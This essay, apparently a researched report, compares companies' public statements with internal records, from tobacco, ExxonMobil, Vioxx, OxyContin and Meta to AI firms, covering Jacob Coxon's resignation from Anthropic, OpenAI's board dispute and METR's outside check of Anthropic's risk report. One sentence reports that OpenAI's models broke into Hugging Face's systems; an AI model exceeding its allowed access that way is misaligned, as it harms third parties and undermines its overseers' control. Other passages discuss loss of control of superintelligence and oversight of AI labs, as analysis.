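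Revisions to a company's filings may reveal more than any single version. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) found that companies tend to repeat the wording of their previous reports. Companies that made larger changes later had lower share returns, and changes to the risk factors were especially informative. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the prospectus as incomplete. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company filed an amended version a week later, with new text on AI safety. A reader can check such versions for places where "could" has become "has", or where a specific admission has disappeared.

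## What did earlier companies say in public about harms they knew of?

A reader who compares two versions of a prospectus can see when "could" becomes "has", but usually can't tell whether the company knew earlier. Only internal records can settle that. Lawsuits, leaks and congressional inquiries have made such records public for several companies outside AI, so anyone can compare what staff wrote to one another with what the company told customers, investors and legislators at the time. A fair comparison needs dates for both and evidence, which is often missing, that the people who spoke knew what their colleagues had written.

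### Cigarettes and oil

Tobacco companies mostly denied harm outright, though they worded the denials carefully. In January 1954 the main American manufacturers placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health," and added that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. Eleven months earlier, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds had surveyed the research for the company and found that the clinical data tended to confirm the link. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, testified to a House subcommittee under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

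A speaker who says "we believe" smoking doesn't harm the lungs is making a claim about their own mind, which is much harder to disprove than a claim about lungs. A speaker can also say there is "no proof" of almost any finding by setting the standard of proof high enough. A paralegal leaked thousands of papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, state lawsuits forced the industry to release millions more, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

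The most systematic comparison of public and private statements concerns the oil company ExxonMobil. After journalists reported in 2015 that Exxon's scientists had studied global warming since the 1970s, the company invited the public to read its documents. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017), by Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes of Harvard, sorted 187 documents from 1977 to 2014 by whether each treated climate change as real, human-caused, serious and solvable. After allowing for reasonable doubt, they found that 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused. Only 12% of the company's advertisements in *The New York Times* did, and 81% expressed doubt.

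ExxonMobil called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and described the researchers as activists. In a formal reply in 2020, one of its executives made the more substantial objection that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. Most of the earlier advertisements were Mobil's, while most of the internal documents and scientific papers were Exxon's, so a gap between the advertisements and the documents might show only that the two companies disagreed. Supran and Oreskes answered with additional documents, reporting that Mobil had also been doing mainstream climate research while its advertisements questioned the science, that Exxon had spread doubt too, and that the merged company continued to do so.

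Supran and Oreskes applied the same rules to every document, so their result does not depend on a few damaging quotations. But their sample of internal documents was limited to what the company and others had released. What Exxon knew was also not simply a secret, since its scientists had published their findings in journals that anyone could read. Those journal articles revealed more about what the company knew than anything it told newspaper readers.

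### Painkillers and antidepressants

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. In March 2000 the company announced the results of VIGOR, a trial of more than 8,000 patients that compared the drug with naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems, but 0.5% of patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen. Merck's press release disclosed the difference but presented it as a benefit of naproxen, which the company thought protected the heart. In an internal e-mail that month, Merck's head of research wrote that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there". About a month later the company issued a release confirming the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile", according to California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks*.

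Merck also gave its 3,000 sales representatives detailed instructions on what to tell doctors. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005) describes these instructions, based on more than 20,000 pages that Merck had given to a congressional committee. In February 2001, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that doctors should know about the heart attacks in VIGOR. The next day, Merck sent its representatives a bulletin that read "DO NOT INITIATE DISCUSSIONS" about the advisers' meeting or the trial. If a doctor asked, they were to reply, "I cannot discuss the study with you," because it was not on the drug's label. But FDA rules allowed them to discuss safety concerns that were not on the label.

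Representatives refused to discuss VIGOR, a trial with worrying results, but they could show doctors who asked about it a "Cardiovascular Card". The card suggested that patients on Vioxx were eight times less likely to die of heart attacks and strokes than patients on other anti-inflammatory drugs. It left out VIGOR and combined older trials, in which fewer than 300 people had taken the higher dose for more than six months. An FDA reviewer told the committee's staff that it would be "ridiculous" to show doctors such comparisons.

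Merck later used the Vioxx label to respond to concerns about heart attacks. The FDA had proposed a warning that the risk of a heart attack in the VIGOR trial was five times higher with Vioxx. After about six months of negotiation, the April 2002 label instead listed the finding as a precaution and called its significance "unknown". When new research in 2003 again linked the drug to heart attacks, Merck told its representatives to point to that word. "Unknown" was defensible because scientists still disagreed about the cause, but the doctors who heard it would not have known that Merck had spent months resisting a clearer statement.

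In April 2001, Merck's staff combined two trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease and found a significant increase in deaths. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of selective publication, the company did not promptly publish this analysis or tell the FDA about it, and the published reports of the trials called the drug "well tolerated".

The most notorious Merck document is weaker evidence than any of these. Newspapers reported in 2004 that a training paper called "Dodge Ball Vioxx" listed doctors' questions about safety and gave "DODGE!" as the correct response. California Healthline's *Merck Officials Explain Internal Documents Related To Safety Risks of Vioxx* reports that Merck's general counsel said the title referred to a sales-training game. In the Senate Finance Committee's hearing transcript, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), Senator Orrin Hatch,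 who had read the manual, says that a trainee who drew a "dodge" card skipped a question and scored two points. He says he found nothing in the manual that encouraged trainees to dodge real doctors. The bulletins did tell them to avoid the subject, so the criticism of Merck doesn't depend on the card game.

Merck denied acting improperly over Vioxx. Heinley (2006) wrote on its behalf in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* that its marketing had given "balanced and accurate information" about the drug's benefits and risks. The company withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, within a week of receiving new trial data.

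Purdue, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, relied on a hedged claim about abuse. The label that the FDA approved in 1995 said that the tablets released the drug slowly, which "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", without identifying who believed this. Purdue admitted in the *Agreed Statement of Facts* that accompanied its guilty plea in a Virginia federal court in 2007 that it had no clinical studies showing that OxyContin was less addictive or less open to abuse than other painkillers. One of its studies had shown that a drug user could extract about 68% of the opioid from a crushed tablet.

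Some sales representatives dropped the hedge when they talked to doctors. They said the sentence on the label meant that OxyContin was less addictive, caused no "buzz" and could even be used to "weed out" addicts. Some doctors heard a firm promise, even though a lawyer could defend the written sentence as cautious. In such a case, the label alone is a poor guide to what the company wanted people to believe.

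Purdue also used a statement that was close to literally true. A journal article that its staff had helped write described arthritis patients who stopped taking the drug for planned breaks. The article stated that "withdrawal syndrome was not reported as an adverse event" during the breaks, and that patients on low doses could therefore stop suddenly. But investigators had recorded nervousness and insomnia, which can be symptoms of withdrawal. A year before publication, an affiliated company had sent Purdue a list of eight patients with possible withdrawal symptoms, although it noted that their pain might just have returned. A review in February 2001 found eleven such patients. The next month an employee asked whether to write up the new data or whether this would "add to the current negative press and should be deferred." A supervisor replied, "I would not write it up at this point." Between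 that review and the end of June, the company sent its representatives 10,615 more copies of the original article.

Purdue admitted that some supervisors and employees had acted "with the intent to defraud or mislead". Its president, chief legal officer and former chief medical officer also pleaded guilty, but to an offence that did not require them to have known about the false claims. They did not agree that they had known everything in the statement. According to the prosecutors' announcement, *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007), the company and the three executives agreed to pay about $634.5 million. Even after a criminal investigation, the documents could show what Purdue's staff knew without settling what its leaders knew.

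GlaxoSmithKline's Study 329 is a case of selective publication. A company that later merged into GlaxoSmithKline tested its antidepressant paroxetine on teenagers in the 1990s. The drug did no better than a placebo on either main measure the researchers had chosen in advance. An internal position paper from October 1998 advised that it would be "commercially unacceptable to include a statement that efficacy had not been demonstrated". In 2001 a journal article on the trial emphasised other measures and called the drug "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents with major depression.

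The *Canadian Medical Association Journal* published the position paper in 2004, and New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline a few months later. The company said the document was inconsistent with the facts. It settled the lawsuit and agreed to publish summaries of its trials. Independent researchers with access to the trial data concluded in 2015 that the drug had been ineffective and had increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The phrase "generally well tolerated" was vague enough to be used about a trial in which several teenagers had become suicidal, and about Merck's Alzheimer's trials, in which people had died.

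### Facebook and Meta

Facebook's warnings to investors show that a sentence can be true when a company first uses it but misleading later. In its October 2014 quarterly report, Facebook warned that if outside developers broke its rules, users' data "may be improperly accessed or disclosed". In December 2015 it learned that a researcher had passed personality profiles of about 30 million American users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Its annual report the following month still warned that data "may be improperly accessed, used, or disclosed". Facebook did not acknowledge the transfer until March 2018, when two newspapers were about to report it. Its shares fell from $185.09 to $159.39 within a week.

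The 2014 and 2016 reports contained almost the same warning. If a company uses the same phrase before and after it learns of a harm, a listener cannot tell from the phrase whether the harm has occurred.

The people who wrote the reports may not have known either. In its complaint, the SEC (2019) alleged that more than 30 employees, including senior managers, knew of the transfer, but that nobody told those primarily responsible for drafting the filings. Some of these employees attended quarterly meetings where staff were supposed to raise such matters, but the transfer never came up. Facebook's press office had less excuse, because it knew what had happened but twice told reporters in March 2017, "Our investigation to date has not uncovered anything that suggests wrongdoing." According to the SEC's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019), the company settled without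 admitting or denying the allegations.

A 2019 internal presentation at Facebook (now Meta) included the line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In May 2021 the head of Instagram, which the company owns, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". That August, Senator Blumenthal, who questioned Altman two years later, and Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Zuckerberg for the company's research on young people's mental health. In its reply, the company left out the internal studies and said there was no consensus on how much screen time was "too much".

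Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had already copied thousands of internal pages, and *The Wall Street Journal* published the findings in September. Facebook objected that the one-in-three figure applied only to girls who already had body image problems. It also said that on 11 of 12 issues, more of the teenage girls who were struggling thought Instagram helped than thought it made things worse. The company was right that surveys like these cannot prove the app caused harm, but it should have published them with that explanation instead of leaving them out of its reply to senators who had asked for them.

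Meta had also tried a stronger kind of study in 2020, asking people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a week, according to court filings by American school districts that Reuters reported in November 2025. Those who did reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project, and a spokesman later said its method was flawed. In January 2024 Zuckerberg told the Senate that "the existing body of scientific work" had not shown a causal link between social media and worse mental health among young people. Many independent researchers would have agreed, but listeners could not tell whether he was including Meta's unpublished research.

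Juries have since seen many of Meta's internal records. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its platforms, and imposed $375 million in penalties. A judge later ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million (Ortutay and Yu, 2026, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*). Also in March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Meta is contesting both outcomes, and a finding of negligence does not imply that any executive lied.

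Other cases ended without a verdict. In August, Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state, and two months later it settled with two teenagers as their trial began, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Meta reached the agreement with the states before Zuckerberg was due to testify, as Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports. The size of the state settlements suggests that Meta feared losing, but it doesn't show what Zuckerberg knew or when.

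The largest penalty followed plain statements. In 2010, Zuckerberg promised Facebook's users, "We do not and never will sell any of your information to anyone" (Hendricks, 2026, *Potential $219 billion penalty*). In September 2026, another New Mexico jury found that the company had misled the state's residents about privacy and counted almost 44 million violations. The judge ordered it to pay $25 billion, writing that Facebook had promised users control of their data and that "this was false" (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The jury rejected the state's claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). Meta says it expects to win on appeal. Executives at other companies could reasonably conclude that plain promises are dangerous,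 whether or not they have anything to hide.

### How typical are the famous cases?

These cases are famous because something went badly wrong and someone obtained the files. Anyone can read Merck's bulletins in the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Vioxx Marketing Collection*, but most companies have never had to release their internal documents. Waxman acknowledged in his memo that he could not say whether Merck had behaved better or worse than other drug companies, because his committee had received no documents from Pfizer about its competing painkillers.

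The scandals can show how often companies that hid a harm were vague about it. A listener needs to know how often vague companies are hiding a harm, which can be a very different number. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 companies are hiding a serious harm they have measured, and that 45 of those 50 are vague when asked about safety. Suppose also that half of the other 950 are vague, because their lawyers prefer it or because they don't know the answer.

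| | Vague | Clear | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding a measured harm | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not hiding one | 475 | 475 | 950 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

Of the 520 vague companies, 45 are hiding something, so a vague answer raises the probability that a company is hiding something from 5% to about 9%. A historian who studied only the 50 guilty companies would find that 90% had been vague, and might wrongly conclude that vagueness is a strong warning sign.

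Nobody knows how often companies conceal harms they know of. Companies eventually withdraw about 4% of new drugs because of serious harms that earlier trials had missed, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, a study of the drug sold as Vioxx. This figure doesn't measure concealment, because a manufacturer may withdraw a drug as soon as it learns of the harm, and a company that successfully hides a harm may never withdraw the drug. The famous cases could therefore make concealment look more common or rarer than it is.

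Some companies act quickly when they learn of a harm. On 30 November 2006 Pfizer's chief executive told investors that torcetrapib, a heart drug in a trial of 15,000 people, would be one of the most important drugs of its generation. Two days later the trial's independent safety board reported 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 among the rest. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug, after spending about $800 million on it. The company had not been allowed to see the results while the trial was running, but when two such announcements are only days apart, an honest mistake can look like concealment in hindsight.

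Internal documents can also suggest more harm than there turns out to be. In 1992 Dow Corning released memos in which staff worried about leaks from its silicone breast implants and about how little it had tested them. Thousands of women sued, many claiming that the implants had caused diseases throughout the body, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 1995. In 1999 a review by the Institute of Medicine, an American scientific body, found no good evidence that implants caused such diseases, although ruptures and other local problems were common. The employees' worries, which the memos documented well, were poor evidence that the worst of the alleged harms was real.

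Pfizer's statements about celecoxib, a painkiller that competed with Vioxx, are harder to classify because the company may have been partly right despite being less than candid about its evidence. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* reports that Pfizer told an FDA hearing in 2005 that the drug did not cause heart attacks, although it had unpublished evidence to the contrary. A large trial published in 2016 found that moderate doses were no riskier for the heart than two older painkillers.

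The chemical company DuPont made a public commitment before anyone had measured the harm. In 1974 two chemists predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the theory but promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. It then spent years opposing regulation. In early March 1988 its chief executive told three senators who had reminded him of the promise that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after an international panel of scientists reported ozone losses, DuPont announced that it would phase the gases out. It also stood to profit from selling substitutes, so its motives were mixed. The promise was clear enough for outsiders to hold DuPont to it, though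 the company took years to act on it.

### What is different about AI

Merck, Purdue and Meta had data about people already using their products, but no AI company can have comparable data on human extinction. If Altman privately thinks the odds are higher than "very low" suggests, he is withholding an opinion, and a leaked memo would show what he believed but not whether he was right.

The public statements also point in opposite directions. The tobacco companies and ExxonMobil cast doubt on harms that outside scientists were trying to establish. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that treats extinction as a serious risk, and Amodei has publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. No cigarette manufacturer in 1954 offered a comparable estimate of deaths from its products. None of these earlier companies benefited from overstating the hazards of its own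 product, so people who think AI leaders exaggerate the danger need a different precedent.

The comparison fits better where AI companies have measured something, such as how often their models help with dangerous requests, how many security incidents have occurred, or whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier. Like Merck and Facebook, a company can respond to such questions by citing a different study or by describing something that has already happened as merely possible. A leader's frankness about extinction is little reassurance on these questions, because admitting a speculative future danger may hurt a company less than admitting a present one that customers can sue over.

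Meta is both one of these earlier companies and an AI company. The verdicts against it are a good reason to ask for evidence when it makes claims about the measured effects of its AI products on users. They are much weaker evidence about whether Zuckerberg was sincere when he dismissed the fear of an AI takeover in 2016, because he had no hidden test result that could have settled the question.

Climate change and the ozone layer are the closest parallels to catastrophic AI risk, because companies had to talk about both while much of the harm was still a forecast. But Exxon's scientists used physical models that outsiders could check, and in 2023 Supran, Oreskes and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf found that most of the company's projections of global warming had been accurate. AI companies have no similarly tested model of how a catastrophe would happen, which makes their leaders'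 claims of ignorance more believable than ExxonMobil's advertisements were. AI leaders could still say what evidence would make them stop, as DuPont did in 1975.

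## Do insiders and internal records contradict what AI leaders say in public?

Outsiders have seen far fewer internal records from AI companies than from Merck or ExxonMobil. They do have accounts from people who resigned, documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and a detailed outside check of a public statement by Anthropic. In each case, somebody's private view seems to differ from a public statement, but it isn't always clear that anyone was hiding anything.

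If a chief executive calls the risk of catastrophe "very low" and a researcher at the same company puts it at 15%, they may simply disagree. The evidence of concealment would be much stronger if the chief executive had written "about 15%" to a colleague that same week, though readers would still need to check that both answers referred to the same outcome and that the private one was sincere. Sincerity matters less when the company has measured what it is describing. If the people who drafted a public statement knew the measured figure and chose words that suggested a more reassuring one, they misled readers, whatever they believed about the danger.

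### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that neither was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought many at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

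The next day, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him admitting that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make it reliably do what people intend. He added that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to find one. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger stressed that current models posed little risk and that he was worried about what they might help to build. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, agreed in a personal capacity that developers thought their technology could cause extinction, and named commercial pressure as one reason they carried on.

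The company's official answer was much vaguer. A spokesperson said that Anthropic had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", a phrase compatible with both Hubinger's figure and one a hundred times smaller.

Amodei did not distance himself from either man. In an essay published on 12 September, he argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", as PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, points out that the two men agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean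 halting model training or technical progress".

Amodei also said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He doesn't name a company or a specific false statement in that sentence, so nobody can check the accusation from the quote alone.

Altman responded in the interview where he said that no gamble with humanity was acceptable. He also told Shontell that OpenAI's share sale was "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not happen until 2027, and he alluded to a pact with other companies to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". Axios reported that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment.

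### What was new in September?

Amodei had been giving similar odds since 2023, although for a vaguer outcome. Anthropic had also already admitted, in substance, that there was no plan. "Core Views on AI Safety", an essay it published in March 2023, said that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. Hubinger added a specific outcome and a time span, in words that were clearly not about jobs.

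He was unusually frank for someone still working at a leading company, and several colleagues publicly agreed with him. According to paddo, colleagues mostly stayed silent when Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and when Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026.

The biggest change was the size of the audience. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's and 1 million for Sharma's. paddo attributes the larger audience to the colleagues who confirmed the story. Another explanation is that people were already anxious after July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims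 AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), Forlini thinks both played a part.

The episode is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic had hidden its view of the risk. Most people who were shocked had never read the essays and interviews in which its leaders had stated it.

Coxon's claim that executives soften their language for the press and express fear in private is more serious, but it has less evidence behind it. He named nobody and released no messages. Forlini wanted "receipts", and she quotes another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, who objected that Coxon had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public. Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, but not that any particular executive says one thing to reporters and another to colleagues. An executive who tells the press that the risk is "non-zero" and tells a friend "I'm frightened" hasn't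 contradicted himself, since a 5% chance of extinction would frighten most people.

Coxon had also not been at Anthropic for long. He had joined in July, according to a report that paddo cites, and some critics say he stayed six weeks. That gave him little time to learn how its executives talk in private, though he may have heard the same thing at OpenAI. He gave up his Anthropic shares shortly before the company was due to go public, which is a good reason to think he meant what he wrote, but he could still have been wrong about other people.

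People who resign in protest are also unrepresentative. To use invented numbers, if 2% of a company's 2,000 researchers were frightened enough to quit, that could produce 40 resignations, whatever the other 1,960 thought. Those who stay are a selected group too, because the most worried have left and the rest have shares and careers to protect. Hubinger and Marks are useful witnesses because they stayed and still agreed with much of what Coxon wrote. But they chose to speak, and colleagues who thought the risk was negligible had little reason to do so. An anonymous survey of the whole research staff would be better evidence of what they believe than individual posts.

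If Coxon was right about OpenAI, his account makes Altman look more sincere. If Altman's colleagues had not absorbed the stakes, he may not have either, and could have called the odds of extinction "very low" without hiding anything.

### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

The best-known charge against Altman came from OpenAI's board, which removed him on 17 November 2023 and said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Within five days, after nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

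The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. After reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the lawyers attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's statements to investors. They also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman said he should have handled a dispute with one former director "with more grace and care".

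Two months later Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, gave a more specific account on a podcast. She said he had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes were working. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, responded by pointing to the review's conclusion about safety. Toner's account and that conclusion can both be true, because a director can stop trusting a chief executive who misdescribes a safety process without thinking that any product is dangerous. Both sides also had an interest in their version, since Toner had a decision to defend and the new board wanted the matter closed.

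Musk's lawsuit later brought out more of the directors' evidence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had also voted to remove Altman. In an October 2025 deposition, he testified about a 52-page memo he had sent to the independent directors, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever said he got much of the supporting material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and acknowledged that he knew some of it only second-hand. He had written the memo to persuade the directors to act, so it is more like a case against Altman than a private record of events.

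According to a *Wall Street Journal* report from March 2025, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a joint safety review. When Murati asked the company's top lawyer, he said he had not told Altman that. If that account is accurate, it is a good reason to ask for documents whenever Altman says that a model has passed a review. It is weak evidence about whether he meant it when he called the odds of extinction "very low", because a person can misreport what a lawyer said and still be sincere about those odds. An honest misunderstanding could also explain the conflicting accounts.

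### Private messages can be persuasion too

The lawsuit also produced emails from OpenAI's early days, including some about safety. In May 2015, three months after his alarmed blog post, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop people from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In June he told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the new laboratory. These emails match what he was saying in public.

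Altman's emails to Musk are not quite independent confirmation of his beliefs, however, because he was asking Musk to back the project and Musk was already known to fear AI. Someone who cared little about the danger would have had good reason to write the same emails. Private messages also have an audience, and the people who write them usually want something from that audience, so they can be less honest than readers tend to assume.

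An email from January 2016 comes closer to showing a gap between public and private statements. In its launch announcement the previous month, OpenAI had said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. In the email, Sutskever told Musk, Altman and their co-founder Greg Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He worried that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, at least "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

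OpenAI released this exchange itself in 2024, to show that Musk had known about the plan. The public announcement wasn't false, since it contained no promise to publish forever. But it left out the founders' expectation that openness would end, which a researcher deciding whether to join would have wanted to know. This is a fairly clear case of strategic omission, because within a few weeks the same small group told one another more about the subject than they told the public. They omitted a plan, though, rather than an estimate of the danger.

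### An outside check on Anthropic

The closest comparison between a company's private and public accounts involves Anthropic. Its safety policy requires it to track how much AI is speeding up its own research, because a company whose models build better models could advance faster than its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

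Anthropic also wrote a private version, which it showed to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

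"Not yet by a factor of 2" was true as a best guess, and the authors may have believed it. But they knew the estimate was close to 2, and the public wording would have fit an estimate of 1.3 just as well. A reader who treated it like Grossman's "at least six" apples and assumed the true figure was just under 2 would have been right.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold with the models it had on 15 July. Anthropic's report understated the acceleration, but METR agreed with its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold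 for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

METR also made its own estimate. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate does not by itself prove the August report wrong, because it covers a later date and includes improvements that had nothing to do with AI. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

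The investigation also gives reason to be careful about relying on insiders. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice the old rate. Both can be true, since an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait for a training run, but anyone who took an employee's impression as a measure of the whole company could be badly misled. The staff also disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR's own guess was about 80%. If people with access to the data disagree about something the company measures, they will disagree at least as much about extinction, so no single figure can represent what "Anthropic" believes.

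Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

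The reason is plausible for details of how Anthropic trains its models, which rivals would want, so we can infer little from those redactions about whether the hidden evidence is alarming. It is a much weaker excuse for the wording in August, because writing "about two" instead of "not yet two" would have given a competitor almost no useful information.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It did so midway through the investigation, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question. Anthropic had volunteered a figure of about 6% for safety in September, and an outside check could have shown whether that was typical. The decision is hard to explain as a way to protect secrets, because a simple percentage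 would have been of limited use to rivals. Perhaps the check was too much work, but the 6% figure is a little less trustworthy than if METR had confirmed it.

METR was not fully independent of Anthropic. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and one member of its team had negotiated a job offer from Anthropic before declining it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it some reason to soften its criticism.

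Anthropic didn't consistently play down the acceleration either. Amodei made it the first concern in his September essay, two months before METR published its results. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that people with inside information had been loudly warning the public all along, and he was surprised that anyone found METR's results surprising. Anthropic used its most cautious wording in the formal report, where a higher figure could have had consequences under its own policy.

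Outsiders know about the gap between the two versions only because Anthropic let METR read both. Anthropic had done something similar earlier in the year, when METR (2026) reviewed its February report and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. If a company lets nobody compare its private and public accounts, a discrepancy like this will never come to light, so a lack of known discrepancies is a sign of candour only if someone has been allowed to check.

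## Have stated beliefs about risk predicted what AI companies later did?

Outsiders seldom see what AI leaders write in private, but they can see much of what the companies do. If leaders mean what they say about risk, their companies should keep specific safety promises, take more precautions than companies with less worried leaders, and change course when their leaders become more alarmed. The record on promises is mixed. Companies whose leaders signed the 2023 extinction statement take more precautions, but there are too few companies to tell why. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work soon after their leaders called for caution, though only for weeks.

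### Promises kept, missed and rewritten

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including commitments to test models before release and to report their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

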